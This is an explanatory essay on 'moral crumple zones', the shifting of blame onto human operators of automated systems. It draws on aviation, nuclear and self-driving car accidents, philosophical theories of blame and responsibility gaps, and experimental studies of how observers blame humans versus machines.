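# Moral crumple zones: blaming the human supervisor of an automated system

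## What is a moral crumple zone?

A moral crumple zone is the position of a human operator who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had limited control over. The operator may be a pilot, a control room technician, or the person behind the wheel of a car that steers itself. The name comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, whose fullest account is Elish (2019), *Moral Crumple Zones*, which examines accidents in highly automated systems and the press coverage that followed.

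Elish took the image from the crumple zone of a car. Engineers build the front of a car to fold in a crash so that the metal, not the people inside, takes the force. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the moral and legal blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology's reputation for soundness.

The analogy is loose in one respect. Engineers put crumple zones into cars on purpose, whereas Elish allows that an operator may end up in this position "accidentally or intentionally". She therefore says the term means more than a scapegoat. Someone has to choose a scapegoat, but a moral crumple zone can form without anyone choosing it, if the system leaves the operator as the only person to blame.

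Operators usually end up in this position through one of two arrangements. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a human approves. *When your self-driving car crashes*, a Quartz article from the summer of 2015, describes a feature Tesla had just announced, in which the car would plan a manoeuvre such as overtaking but carry it out only after the driver pressed the turn signal. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a human watches and may intervene, as pilots do when an airliner flies on autopilot. If the human does nothing, the Tesla stays in its lane, while the airliner's autopilot keeps flying. Elish uses "human in the loop" loosely for both arrangements.

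"Responsible" also has several meanings, and much of the argument depends on keeping them apart. Suppose a delivery driver parks a van on a hill and sets the handbrake. The brake cable, which a mechanic fitted badly the day before, snaps, and the van rolls into a shop window. The driver is causally responsible, because parking there contributed to the damage, but not blameworthy, since blame usually requires both sufficient knowledge and sufficient control. The mechanic probably is blameworthy. The firm that owns the van may be liable, meaning that a court can make it pay for the window even though its managers did nothing wrong. In Elish's cases, the operators nearly always have some causal responsibility. She objects that the public, and sometimes officials, go from there to blaming the operators without asking what they knew or could have done.

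### From autopilot lawsuits to the crumple zone

Elish came to the idea through old court cases. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) used the history of the aviation autopilot to study what happens to legal responsibility when a machine takes over work that a person used to do. The press praised the machine. A 1916 newspaper headline announced a device that made airships foolproof, and when an American military aircraft crossed the Atlantic under automatic control in 1947, a *Time* reporter described a crew with little to do except play cards and read. Elish and Hwang found that, despite this praise, the makers of such equipment for the most part did not take on more of the liability when flights went wrong.

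In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small aeroplane crashed in the turbulence behind a large jet, and the plaintiff blamed the air traffic controllers. The court blamed the pilot, who had not switched on an autopilot that would have corrected for the turbulence. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), the plaintiff argued that an unguarded switch had let the crew turn off the autopilot without knowing it. The autopilot's manufacturer won because its manual warned of the danger. Such rulings rest on a one-sentence federal regulation that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and the final authority over it. As Elish and Hwang read the cases, the pilot, and usually the airline, is responsible for the flight whether the pilot uses the autopilot, leaves it off, uses it wrongly, or acts wrongly because it gave faulty information. They called the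 operator in this position a "liability sponge".

The case law is more mixed than the phrase "moral crumple zone" suggests. In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), a malfunctioning autopilot had thrown the aircraft into a sudden manoeuvre and injured a passenger. A California appeal court put the burden of proof on the airline, and no pilot was held responsible. A federal appeal court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer Piper Aircraft after the jury saw enough evidence that the autopilot had malfunctioned. Elish and Hwang accept that manufacturers lose when physical evidence of a defect survives, and note that most crashes destroy it. They say plaintiffs now very rarely win against autopilot makers, but they base this on what two aviation lawyers told them and give no count of verdicts. The cases also show that the party held liable can differ from the party blamed, since the airline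 often paid while the accident report named the pilot.

The phrase "moral crumple zone" was in print by the summer of 2015, in the *Quartz* article, which made a sharper accusation than Elish later did. According to Quartz, designers have an incentive to give a driver just enough control for a court to rule that any crash is the driver's fault. Elish presented a paper on the idea at We Robot, a law and technology conference, on 1 April 2016, and posted the draft, *Moral Crumple Zones* (2016), online two days later. The conference abstract, preserved in the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, describes the human as a component "that is intended to bear the brunt" of the penalties. The words "is intended to" do not appear in Slate's *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016), published that June, or in the 2019 article. Dropping them made the claim easier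 to defend. Elish does not supply evidence of what designers wanted, but a claim about effect needs only evidence of where the blame went.

The conference paper drew its cases from aviation, nuclear energy and automated warfare. The published article leaves out warfare and adds self-driving cars, including the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The argument relies mostly on two older accidents.

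### Three Mile Island

Part of the core of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, melted on 28 March 1979, three months after the reactor entered commercial service. In a reactor of this type, one circuit of water carries heat away from the core and passes it through the walls of thousands of small tubes to a second circuit, where water boils into steam that drives a turbine. If the first circuit loses its water, the core overheats.

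At about four in the morning, maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow in the second circuit. The reactor shut itself down and backup pumps started, as designed. But the operators in the control room did not notice that closed valves on the backup lines were blocking the water. According to Elish, someone had left the valves closed after a routine test two days earlier.

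Then a relief valve opened to let off pressure, as it should have, and stuck open. Water began to drain out of the first circuit. The operators had a light for this valve on their panel, but the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close, not whether the valve had closed. So the operators believed the valve was shut, and water escaped for more than two hours.

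The operators had other evidence of a leak and did not act on it, but they were working in conditions that made evidence hard to use. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and nobody could silence the unimportant ones. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and that the printer logging the alarms ran more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. Above all, the operators had no instrument that directly showed how much cooling water they had. They inferred it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates pressure in the circuit. That tank stayed full while the reactor was losing water.

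Emergency pumps had come on automatically and were injecting 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators had learned in training to worry about overfilling the system, and their only water gauge showed a full tank, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The commission concluded that if they had left the pumps alone, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open. Instead, the reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the core melted.

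Two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed it mainly to human error. An Associated Press story on the regulator's own report began by saying that operators "could not tell what was happening in the reactor", and mentioned only at the end that the control room made it hard to tell. Elish lists people whom this coverage left out. Managers knew that the filters had been clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to test valves in ways that cut corners. The commission's findings add to this list. In 1977, operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with the same make of reactor, had wrongly interfered with emergency cooling when a relief valve stuck. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that supplied both reactors, wrote a memo urging that operators get clear instructions,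 but nobody sent them any.

One part of Elish's evidence is weaker than she makes it. She quotes the commission's statement that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident, and reads it as contrasting faulty people with sound technology. But the commissioners explain that by human problems they mean more than the shortcomings of individuals, and in the next sentence they name the plant's operators, its management and the regulator. They also rejected other investigators' verdict of "operator error" as an account of the fundamental causes, though they agreed that inappropriate operator action was the major factor that turned an incident into a serious accident. The pattern Elish describes is therefore much clearer in the headlines than in the official report. She acknowledges that the expert reports complicated the story,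 but argues that the simple version outlasted them. Twenty years later, a journalist in a television documentary was still saying that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not intervened.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The A330 is a fly-by-wire aircraft, so the pilot's stick sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces. In the normal mode, which Airbus calls Normal Law, the computers override any command that would make the aircraft stall. A stall happens when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and stops producing enough lift. When the computers lose information they need, the aircraft switches to Alternate Law, in which the pilots have direct authority and no protection against stalling.

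Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Without a reliable airspeed reading, the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft reverted to Alternate Law, and an alarm sounded. The pilots could see that something had failed and that they now had to fly the aircraft themselves. They needed to do very little, but one of the two junior pilots at the controls pulled back on the stick and put the aircraft into a climb. Seconds later, a synthetic voice warned of a stall.

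Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down. This is a basic rule of flying, and Elish acknowledges that the pilots should have had the knowledge and time to apply it at this point. But one pilot kept pulling back. The angle between the wing and the oncoming air, normally about 3 degrees at this stage, passed the 10 degrees at which the wing stalls and reached 23. The other pilot tried to take over and pushed forward, but the Airbus lets only one stick control the plane at a time. Neither stick moves to show what the other pilot is doing, so neither man knew they were working against each other. A minute and 17 seconds after the change of mode, the aircraft was still above 30,000 feet and could have recovered.

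The stall warning then made the correct action look wrong. The angle reached 41 degrees, so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the angle came back into the range the computer accepted, and the warning started again. A pilot judging by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose caused the stall and raising it cured it. By then the senior pilot had joined the other two, and he could not work out what was happening either. Shortly before impact, one of them said that they had lost control and understood nothing. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze.

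The French accident investigators concluded in 2012 that the frozen tubes had set off the events and the crew's responses had caused the crash. They also listed the aircraft's feedback to the pilots and the pilots' training among the causes. American news reports led with the pilots' loss of "cognitive control", a phrase from the French report. Further down, a typical story mentioned that Airbus already knew these tubes could ice up and had begun to replace them, but had not yet done so on this aircraft.

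The case for blaming the operators is stronger here than at Three Mile Island, where the instruments misled the staff from the start. The first stall warning was accurate, and it came when the aircraft had plenty of height. Elish answers that automation had weakened the skill the pilots needed. The two junior pilots had spent most of their hours in aircraft that they monitored more than they flew. Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, finds that manual skills decay and attention drifts when automation does the flying. This explanation is plausible, but Elish draws it from general research and a journalist's reconstruction of the flight, and nobody can test it on the crew. If it is right, the airline and the designers share responsibility for the state the pilots were in when the autopilot disconnected.

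### The only part that can fail

Elish connects the Air France crash to how regulators approve equipment. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies an autopilot as a product in its own right. Under its guidance, the autopilot counts as working correctly as long as the pilot gets a specified time to take control when something goes wrong. According to Elish and Hwang, the design must leave the pilot three seconds to respond to a malfunction in climb, cruise and descent, and one second in manoeuvres and on approach. They knew of no studies that supported either number. The guidance is for small aeroplanes, so these figures did not apply to the A330, but they illustrate the reasoning.

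The regulator examines the autopilot alone and assumes that a pilot will take over in time. When the autopilot loses its sensors in flight, it disconnects, as it was certified to do. The pilots, startled and out of practice, misread the situation, and the aircraft crashes. The cause lies in the handover from machine to human, which no certificate covers. Investigators who ask which component departed from its specification will find that the autopilot did not, which leaves the pilot as the only part that can officially have failed.

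Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply the same reasoning to current AI products. In their hypothetical example, a medical chatbot recommends a drug the patient should not take. The hospital has made a nurse the human in the loop, so the nurse takes the blame for not catching the error. As in the Air France case, an organisation introduces a tool and gives a person the job of catching its mistakes without examining whether anyone could do that job.

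Elish's point holds better for certification than for accident investigation. Investigators can look beyond the certificate, and the French ones did, writing about feedback and training as well as the crew. But the gap in certification does explain why nobody had to show beforehand that an ordinary crew could manage the handover.

### When the software takes the blame

Elish does not think that every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s, some of them fatal. When a technician typed a certain sequence of commands quickly, the machine released radiation but displayed an error, which the technician took to mean that no dose had been given. The technician then gave the dose again. Although the technician's own keystrokes had set off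 the harm, the press did not blame her. A 1986 *New York Times* headline attributed a death to a computer mistake, and patients and families sued the manufacturer.

Elish compares the Therac-25 accidents with Three Mile Island and flight 447 to derive the conditions under which she expects moral crumple zones to form. They tend to form right after a highly publicised accident, when reporters need a cause and investigators do not yet have one. The Therac-25 accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators are also most exposed to blame when they can see a failure but cannot understand or correct it. The crews at Three Mile Island and on flight 447 knew that something was wrong and visibly responded in the wrong way, whereas only a patient's complaint of pain could have alerted the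 Therac-25 technicians. Finally, the Therac-25 did not do what its designers intended, while Elish says the systems in the other two accidents performed as designed.

That last contrast fits flight 447 reasonably well but fits Three Mile Island badly. A relief valve that sticks open has not performed as designed, and the President's Commission concluded that equipment failures started the accident. The other conditions are sensible guesses from a very small sample. The Therac-25 case differs from the other two in timing, in what the operator could see and in the kind of fault, so the comparison cannot show which difference kept the blame off the technicians. It also does not show that the right people were blamed. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who used the Therac-25 accidents to show how responsibility is lost when many programmers and executives each contribute a little to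 a harm.

Elish studies how the public perceives blame, mainly in the United States, and says that theories of legal liability are beyond the scope of her article. She thinks public perception affects the law indirectly, through press coverage and official reports, and that people who believe an accident was their own fault may never use their legal rights. She does not argue against automation and credits it with making air travel much safer. She also accepts that the operators made mistakes. She writes that the actions of the Three Mile Island crew "without a doubt" led to the accident and made it worse, but she objects to explanations that consider only the operators' errors. Her evidence of public opinion is what newspapers and broadcasters chose to report, and she did not ask their audiences whom they blamed.

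## When does a supervisor deserve blame?

Elish's complaint about the coverage of Three Mile Island and flight 447 relies on a standard of fair blame. Philosophers usually divide this standard into two conditions, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The control condition is that the person had enough freedom or control in acting, and the knowledge condition is that they were sufficiently aware of the act and its consequences. Most philosophers think that blame requires both conditions and that meeting both is enough.

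The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes one standard view, on which people control an action if they could have done something else. The encyclopedia illustrates the role of knowledge with an example in which John presses a button on a gym wall and starts the treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John seems to have an excuse if he took the button for a light switch, or if he recognised it but had no idea that Mary was there. Before he deserves blame, he may need to be aware of what he is doing, what makes it wrong, what could follow from it and what he could do instead.

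Philosophers disagree about how precise John's foresight must be. Some require him to believe that Mary might break her arm, others only that somebody might get hurt. They also disagree about whether the belief has to be in his mind at the time. A babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and gives her the wrong food is not thinking about the danger, yet seems to deserve blame. If only conscious awareness counted, people could escape blame by avoiding thoughts of danger. Both disputes apply to supervisors of machines. Someone who has watched a reliable system for six months knows in a general way that it can fail, but at three in the morning is probably not thinking about it.

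### Five questions about a supervisor

Devitt (2022), who writes about soldiers working with AI targeting systems, says that people are blameworthy only if they understand the situation, can intervene and have agency over the decision. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, require that a person could in practice have chosen differently and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. For someone whose job is to watch a machine, these requirements amount to five questions.

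1. Did they have the information? The operators at Three Mile Island, with their misleading valve light, did not.
2. Did they have the time? Porter and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect a person to take over an autonomous vehicle instantaneously.
3. Did they have the skill? On Elish's account, the pilots of flight 447 had lost some of theirs.
4. Did they have the authority? A technician may see the error and know the remedy, but need a manager's permission to stop the system.
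5. Would an intervention have worked? If a stop button takes effect only after the current action finishes, pressing it does nothing for the person whom that action harms.

If the answer to any of these questions is clearly no, the supervisor is normally not directly to blame for the harm. Porter and colleagues point out that the answers are often matters of degree, in which case the supervisor may be partly at fault.

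A supervisor may deserve blame even if her stop button does not work. Suppose she sees an error and understands it but cannot be bothered to press the button, not knowing that it is disconnected. The harm would have happened anyway, so it is hard to blame her for it. But some philosophers tie blame to whether people believe they are doing wrong, and on their view she deserves blame for not trying.

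### Ten seconds or thirty minutes

Suppose an electricity company uses software to cut the power to some streets when demand threatens to overload the network. The software picks a circuit, announces the cut, and goes ahead unless the supervisor on duty cancels it, in which case it picks another circuit. One day it picks a circuit that serves a man on a home ventilator. His address is on the company's register of people who must not lose power, but the software has been using an old copy. The supervisor doesn't cancel the cut, and the man dies.

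In one version of the story, the supervisor is Marta, who sees the words "Cutting circuit 14" and has ten seconds to respond. In the other, it is Owen, who works in a different control room with the same software and gets thirty minutes' notice, a list of the addresses on the circuit and the current register.

| Question | Marta | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A circuit number | The addresses and the current register |
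| Time | Ten seconds, when looking up the addresses takes several minutes | Thirty minutes |
| Skill | Can compare two lists | Can compare two lists |
| Authority | May cancel without asking anyone | May cancel without asking anyone |
| An intervention that would have worked | Cancelling would have saved the man | Cancelling would have saved the man |

Marta had the skill, the authority and a working cancel button, and a company that wanted to blame her would stress all three. But she had no more reason to cancel this cut than any other. If she had cancelled it on a hunch, the software would have moved on to another circuit she knew just as little about, and if she had cancelled every cut, the network would have failed. Marta is a nominal supervisor, a person formally in charge of watching an automated system who lacks the information, time, skill or authority to change what it does. She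 could cancel cuts, but she lacked the information to decide which ones to cancel.

Owen probably deserves blame, because he had everything he needed, but whether he does also depends on what else happened in his half hour. If forty such notices arrived together, he had 45 seconds for each, and his position was closer to Marta's than the company's procedures suggest.

### Blame for an earlier choice

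Suppose Owen never saw the notice because he was looking at his phone. He knew nothing about the man when the power went off, so he would escape blame if only his knowledge at that moment counted. Few people would accept this, just as few would excuse a drunk driver for being too drunk to steer. Philosophers handle such cases by "tracing", which holds that a person who lacked knowledge or control at the critical moment can still deserve blame if the lack resulted from an earlier choice made with both. The philosopher Holly Smith calls a choice that leaves someone ignorant a "benighting act". In the gym example, John might have committed one by throwing away the operating booklet without reading it.

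Tracing justifies blaming Owen, because he could have saved the man if he had put the phone down. It gives much weaker grounds for blaming Marta. If she spent her ten seconds on her phone, she neglected her duty and her employer could fairly discipline her. But if she had been paying attention, she would have seen a circuit number and let the cut go ahead. Using the phone did not reduce her control over the outcome, because she never had any. So before tracing a harm to a supervisor's lapse, one has to ask the five questions again about an attentive person in the same position.

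Even when a supervisor's lapse matters, other people may also be at fault. Porter and colleagues say that the safety driver in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe was certainly negligent, but they object that she alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures.

Tracing also has a problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Michael Zimmerman. Suppose Owen could not read the register because he had skipped a training session. If blame requires awareness, he deserves blame for skipping it only if he realised at the time that this was wrong and might leave him ignorant. If he sincerely thought the session was a waste of time, the question becomes whether he deserves blame for that belief, which depends on a still earlier choice. Zimmerman and others conclude that people deserve blame much less often than we suppose.

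This argument would excuse almost every lapse of attention by a supervisor, since people seldom decide to stop paying attention. Most writers avoid this result by asking what a person could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not they did. That seems the better test for supervisors, but it also makes the employer's conduct relevant. Owen could reasonably have foreseen that skipping the session was dangerous only if somebody had made clear what it was for. Devitt likewise excuses poorly informed people, unless their own actions kept them from the information.

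### Accepting a job that nobody can do

The company may trace the cause of the death further back, to Marta's decision to take the job. Her contract makes her responsible for every cut on her shift, and nobody forced her to sign it.

Tracing works only if Marta met the two conditions when she signed. She may not have known what the job was like, since people usually discover how little a screen shows them after they start. The company knew from the beginning because it chose the ten seconds and the wording of the alert. If Marta did not know and had no reason to, tracing fails.

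Suppose Marta did know. Porter and colleagues hold that a responsibility attached to a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable in practice with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. Marta cannot reasonably be expected to catch a wrong address in ten seconds from a circuit number. Her signature does not change that, so she does not fall short of any reasonable duty when she misses one.

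Marta may still have done something else wrong. If regulators and customers believe that a human checks each cut, she helps maintain a false belief by sitting in the chair. If the company could not run the software without a named supervisor, she also helped put it into use by accepting the job. Someone who knowingly takes such a post and tells nobody deserves some blame, even if another person would have taken it, since that person could offer the same excuse. But Marta's fault is lending her name to a sham, not failing to save the man, and it does not reduce the fault of the people who set up the sham.

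Suppose Marta would have lost her job if she had refused. Porter and colleagues treat duress as a reason why a person lacks control, and Devitt says that people under coercion are not morally accountable for what they do. Neither settles whether the threat of dismissal is serious enough to count as duress or coercion. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, distinguish justifications from excuses. A justification shows that the conduct was not faulty, whereas an excuse concedes the fault but gives a reason not to blame the person for it. If the risk looked small and Marta reported the problem in writing, she may have been justified in staying. If she expected deaths and kept quiet because she needed the wages, she did wrong, but she has at least a partial excuse. Her excuse is stronger if the company is the only employer in town and weaker if she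 had other offers.

The threat also weakens the company's argument that Marta chose freely. If a manager told her to sign or leave, the company cannot rely much on her signature, and the manager is at fault too.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

In Marta's case somebody was at fault, because the register was out of date and ten seconds was too short. Suppose instead that the company had been careful throughout, but its software, which had learned from data, made a fatal choice that nobody could have predicted. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem a "responsibility gap", in which an automated system causes harm but no human seems to meet the conditions for blame.

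Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007, in a passage quoted in Danaher's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017). He argued that the more autonomous a weapon becomes, the less fair it is to hold its designers responsible for what it does. Holding the machine responsible makes no sense, because nobody can punish it. If we blame the officer who ordered its use, officers will sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control". Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons. A nominal supervisor has a stronger case against being blamed than the officer, who at least decided to send the weapon out.

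Critics reply that the ordinary ideas of negligence and recklessness already cover most of these cases. *In the loop, out of sync*, a conference abstract from 2026, summarises this position. An officer who releases a weapon knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour has taken a risk, and may have been reckless. How far this reply succeeds depends on the dispute about foresight. If blame requires foreseeing the particular error, unpredictable machines do create gaps in responsibility. If foreseeing that somebody might die is enough, knowing that a machine is unpredictable counts against whoever uses it.

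Even on the broader view, if the software saves many more lives than human dispatchers did, using it was justified, and an unpredictable death may be nobody's fault. The same is true of a well-run ambulance service, so this responsibility gap is not unique to AI. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, similarly locate the problem in how we think about responsibility, not in advanced technology. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) goes further and attributes any accountability gap from military AI to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. That describes Marta's employer well, but it is too strong as a claim about every case, because an institution can take reasonable care and still cause a death.

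Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven treat the gap as something designers can prevent. In 2018 they proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control" over an automated system. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Baum and colleagues explain that a system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. The electricity software fails this test because it would have cut circuit 14 whether or not a man there needed a ventilator. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or operating the system must understand what it can do and be in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it. Unlike tracing blame to an earlier choice, this condition concerns how people set the system up and doesn't imply that anyone did something wrong.

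A system with nobody supervising it could meet both conditions, if its designers built it to respond to the right reasons and understood its limits. Marta's presence does not help the electricity software meet either. The software fails to track what matters with or without her, and she does not know enough about it to be the person the tracing condition requires, even if the company names her as that person. Baum and colleagues conclude that if nobody can genuinely oversee an AI agent, the people responsible should put off using it.

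The theory leaves open whose reasons count. The company may care mostly about protecting its network cheaply, and the software may track that aim perfectly. Baum and colleagues cite the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp, who argues that the system must respond to good reasons, whether or not those in charge care about them. The theory is also more useful before an accident than after. It identifies what the electricity system lacked, but deciding who deserves blame for that still requires asking what the designers and managers knew and could have done.

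### Signing for it in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in a military conflict. They propose that a person of "sufficiently high standing" agree beforehand to be responsible for whatever the autonomous machines do, even if nothing else connects that person to the harm. They call this "blank check" responsibility. In return for the prestige of the office, its holder gives up some freedom and accepts a future that a machine will partly determine.

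This has familiar parallels. Patients who consent to an operation accept its known risks, and people who take a job acquire duties they did not have before. If the head of the electricity company agreed in advance to answer for every cut, the dead man's family would know whom to approach. She could also order someone to update the register, and would have a strong reason to do so.

The proposal can settle who is liable, but it cannot make an innocent person blameworthy, because blame depends on fault and signing does not create a fault. If the head of the company did everything she should have done, it makes no more sense to resent her after she signs than before. If she was careless, she deserves blame whether or not she signs. She can, however, agree to a duty to explain, to pay or to resign. The law already allows punishment without fault in some areas, and Porter and colleagues note that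 regulatory offences often require no guilty state of mind.

It also depends heavily on who signs. In the exchange Champagne and Tonkens describe, the signer gets something substantial from the institution. If the company copies the same clause into Marta's contract, she gives up as much as the head of the company would and gets no prestige, no power over the software and perhaps no real chance to refuse. The clause would make her a moral crumple zone, which the requirement that the signer have high standing rules out.

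### Answering without being at fault

Maximilian Kiener thinks the problem is that too many people are responsible. *AI and Responsibility* (Kiener 2024) separates blameworthiness from answerability, which is being open to a demand to explain and justify oneself. On his account, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong.

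Kiener relies on the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver shrugged and called it bad luck, he would show contempt for the parents. They are entitled to ask him what happened, and he owes them an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and could not have stopped in time. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what we expect from the driver, but accepts that the argument is not conclusive. Someone could reply that the driver owes the parents only the decency any bystander would owe them, which does not depend on responsibility. But the parents seem to have a claim on the driver that they do not have on a bystander, and Kiener's account explains why.

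He then applies the idea to a self-driving car. Carol designed its software, and Dan operates and monitors the car. The car speeds up and crashes because of both a software anomaly and a setting Dan chose, though either alone would have caused the crash. Neither person was careless, but Kiener considers both fully answerable because one person's responsibility does not reduce another's. If each had contributed only part of the cause, both would still have to answer, though perhaps with different urgency.

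This removes the assumption that once the operator has answered for the harm, no one else has to, which is one of the things that make a moral crumple zone possible. Marta would owe the family an explanation, and so would the engineers who wrote the alert and the manager who approved the ten-second limit. Marta could explain that she had ten seconds to respond and that the alert gave her only a circuit number.

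Whether Marta meets Kiener's own conditions is less clear. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people cannot be answerable for a harm they had no opportunity to respond to. According to Baum and colleagues, Kiener replies that they could have taken precautions earlier. The lorry driver could check his brakes and drive slowly, but Marta could not change the alert, lengthen the ten seconds or update the register. The only precaution she could take was to complain, so the family can fairly ask her whether she did.

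Kiener admits that dealing with so many answerable people is hard in practice. He suggests it may be right to approach those who bear more responsibility first, which would put Marta near the end. But her name is in the log for that evening, and the family may never learn who chose the ten seconds.

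## Whom do observers blame when human and machine both fail?

Answering the five questions leads to a fairly clear verdict on Marta, but the dead man's family, a newspaper reader or a juror may never ask them. Psychologists study how people assign blame by having them read a short invented story, or vignette, and rate how much blame each party deserves, often from 0 to 100. They give different groups versions that vary in a detail, such as whether the supervisor could have overridden the machine, and compare the ratings.

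### Two drivers in one car

Between 2016 and 2019, a team led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran five experiments about cars that a human and a machine drive together. Each car had a main driver, who steered, and a stand-by driver, who watched and was supposed to step in if the main driver made a mistake. Either could be a person or a machine. In a Tesla on Autopilot, the machine drives and the human stands by. In Toyota's Guardian system, the human drives and the machine can override them in an emergency.

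In every story, the car kills a pedestrian. In a bad intervention, the main driver correctly keeps the car on course, but the stand-by driver swerves into the pedestrian. In a missed intervention, the main driver keeps the car on a course that will hit the pedestrian and the stand-by driver does nothing, although swerving into the next lane would have saved everyone. The Uber crash in Tempe resembled a missed intervention, since neither the car nor the safety driver braked in time.

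In one experiment, 786 Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, rated how much each driver was to blame for a death and how much each had caused it. In cases of bad intervention, the driver who had made the mistake scored about 64 points higher on the combined ratings than the driver who had not. Whether the mistaken driver was a person or a machine made no clear difference.

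When both drivers were at fault after a missed intervention, the same participants blamed humans about 17 points more than machines. The researchers attributed the gap to leniency towards machines that had a human partner. Participants gave a driving machine a blame rating of 68 out of 100 when another machine was on stand-by, but 57.2 for the same mistake when a human was. A machine on stand-by also received 68 beside another machine, but 53.4 beside a human driver. In a separate experiment, a machine driving alone received 75.6, and one with a human on stand-by received 59.5.

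These results support Elish's claim that a human operator protects the technology's reputation, but they do not test whether the operator had limited control. The vignettes presented the human's inaction as a decision and did not suggest that the human lacked time or information, so participants had good reason to blame the human.

The extra blame on the human after a missed intervention also varied a great deal between the five experiments.

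| Story | Date | Participants | Extra blame on the human, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain account of a clear mistake, all four pairings of human and machine | September 2017 | 786 Mechanical Turk workers | 16.9 |
| Plain account of a clear mistake, with single-driver cars for comparison | May 2017 | 382 Mechanical Turk workers | 17.5 |
| Choice between killing one pedestrian and killing five | November 2016 | 389 Mechanical Turk workers | 3.6 |
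| Crash written up as a newspaper report | January 2019 | 375 Mechanical Turk workers | 10.7 |
| Crash written up as a newspaper report | March 2019 | 2,000 people representative of the US population | 2.6 |

The second and third rows include only the people who read about shared driving. In the third row, a driver stays on course and kills five people instead of swerving and killing one. Many people doubt that a driver should swerve into someone who was in no danger, so neither driver had clearly made a mistake, which may explain the small gap.

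The newspaper reports made the story more realistic, and the researchers now asked only about blame, no longer about who had caused the death. Either change could explain why the gap fell from 17 points to 11. The fall from 10.7 to 2.6 is easier to interpret, because the polling company YouGov showed the same reports to a different group of people. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the margins of error are about 6 to 15 points for the Mechanical Turk workers and about 1 to 4 for YouGov's national sample. The YouGov participants were older, with a median age of 49, compared with 32 or 33 for the workers in the first two rows.

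The national sample is the best guide to what Americans in general think. On average, its members gave the car or its maker about 66 points out of 100 and the human only 2.6 points more. This small gap is weak support for the MIT team's fear that juries would excuse manufacturers when human and machine both fail, which led the team to suggest that federal regulation should set safety standards instead. The finding that machines get less blame when they have a human partner than when they are fully automated would be better support, but the team measured this only among Mechanical Turk workers, because the newspaper experiments did not include a fully automated car.

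### The distracted driver

The MIT stories left out how able the driver was to respond. Researchers at Delft University of Technology added this in a 2022 study of 250 licensed drivers recruited online. In their story, a partially automated car has driven itself without trouble for a long time when a critical situation arises. The car signals its driver, Robyn, to take over. Robyn fails to do so, and the car crashes.

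In one version Robyn was paying attention. In the others Robyn had been distracted for seconds or minutes, by using the car's entertainment system or by thinking about something else. Each participant read one version and rated how aware Robyn was of the situation, whether Robyn could have taken control, and how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer were.

Participants rated the distracted driver about 31 points less aware than the attentive one, and the less aware they thought Robyn was, the less able they thought Robyn was to take control. But their ratings of Robyn's ability were almost unrelated to their ratings of Robyn's responsibility. They held the distracted driver about 10 points more responsible than the attentive one, though the margin of error runs from almost nothing to 21 points. It made no difference whether Robyn had chosen the distraction. In every version, participants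 held the car and its maker far less responsible than the driver, and they did not hold them more responsible when the driver was less able to respond.

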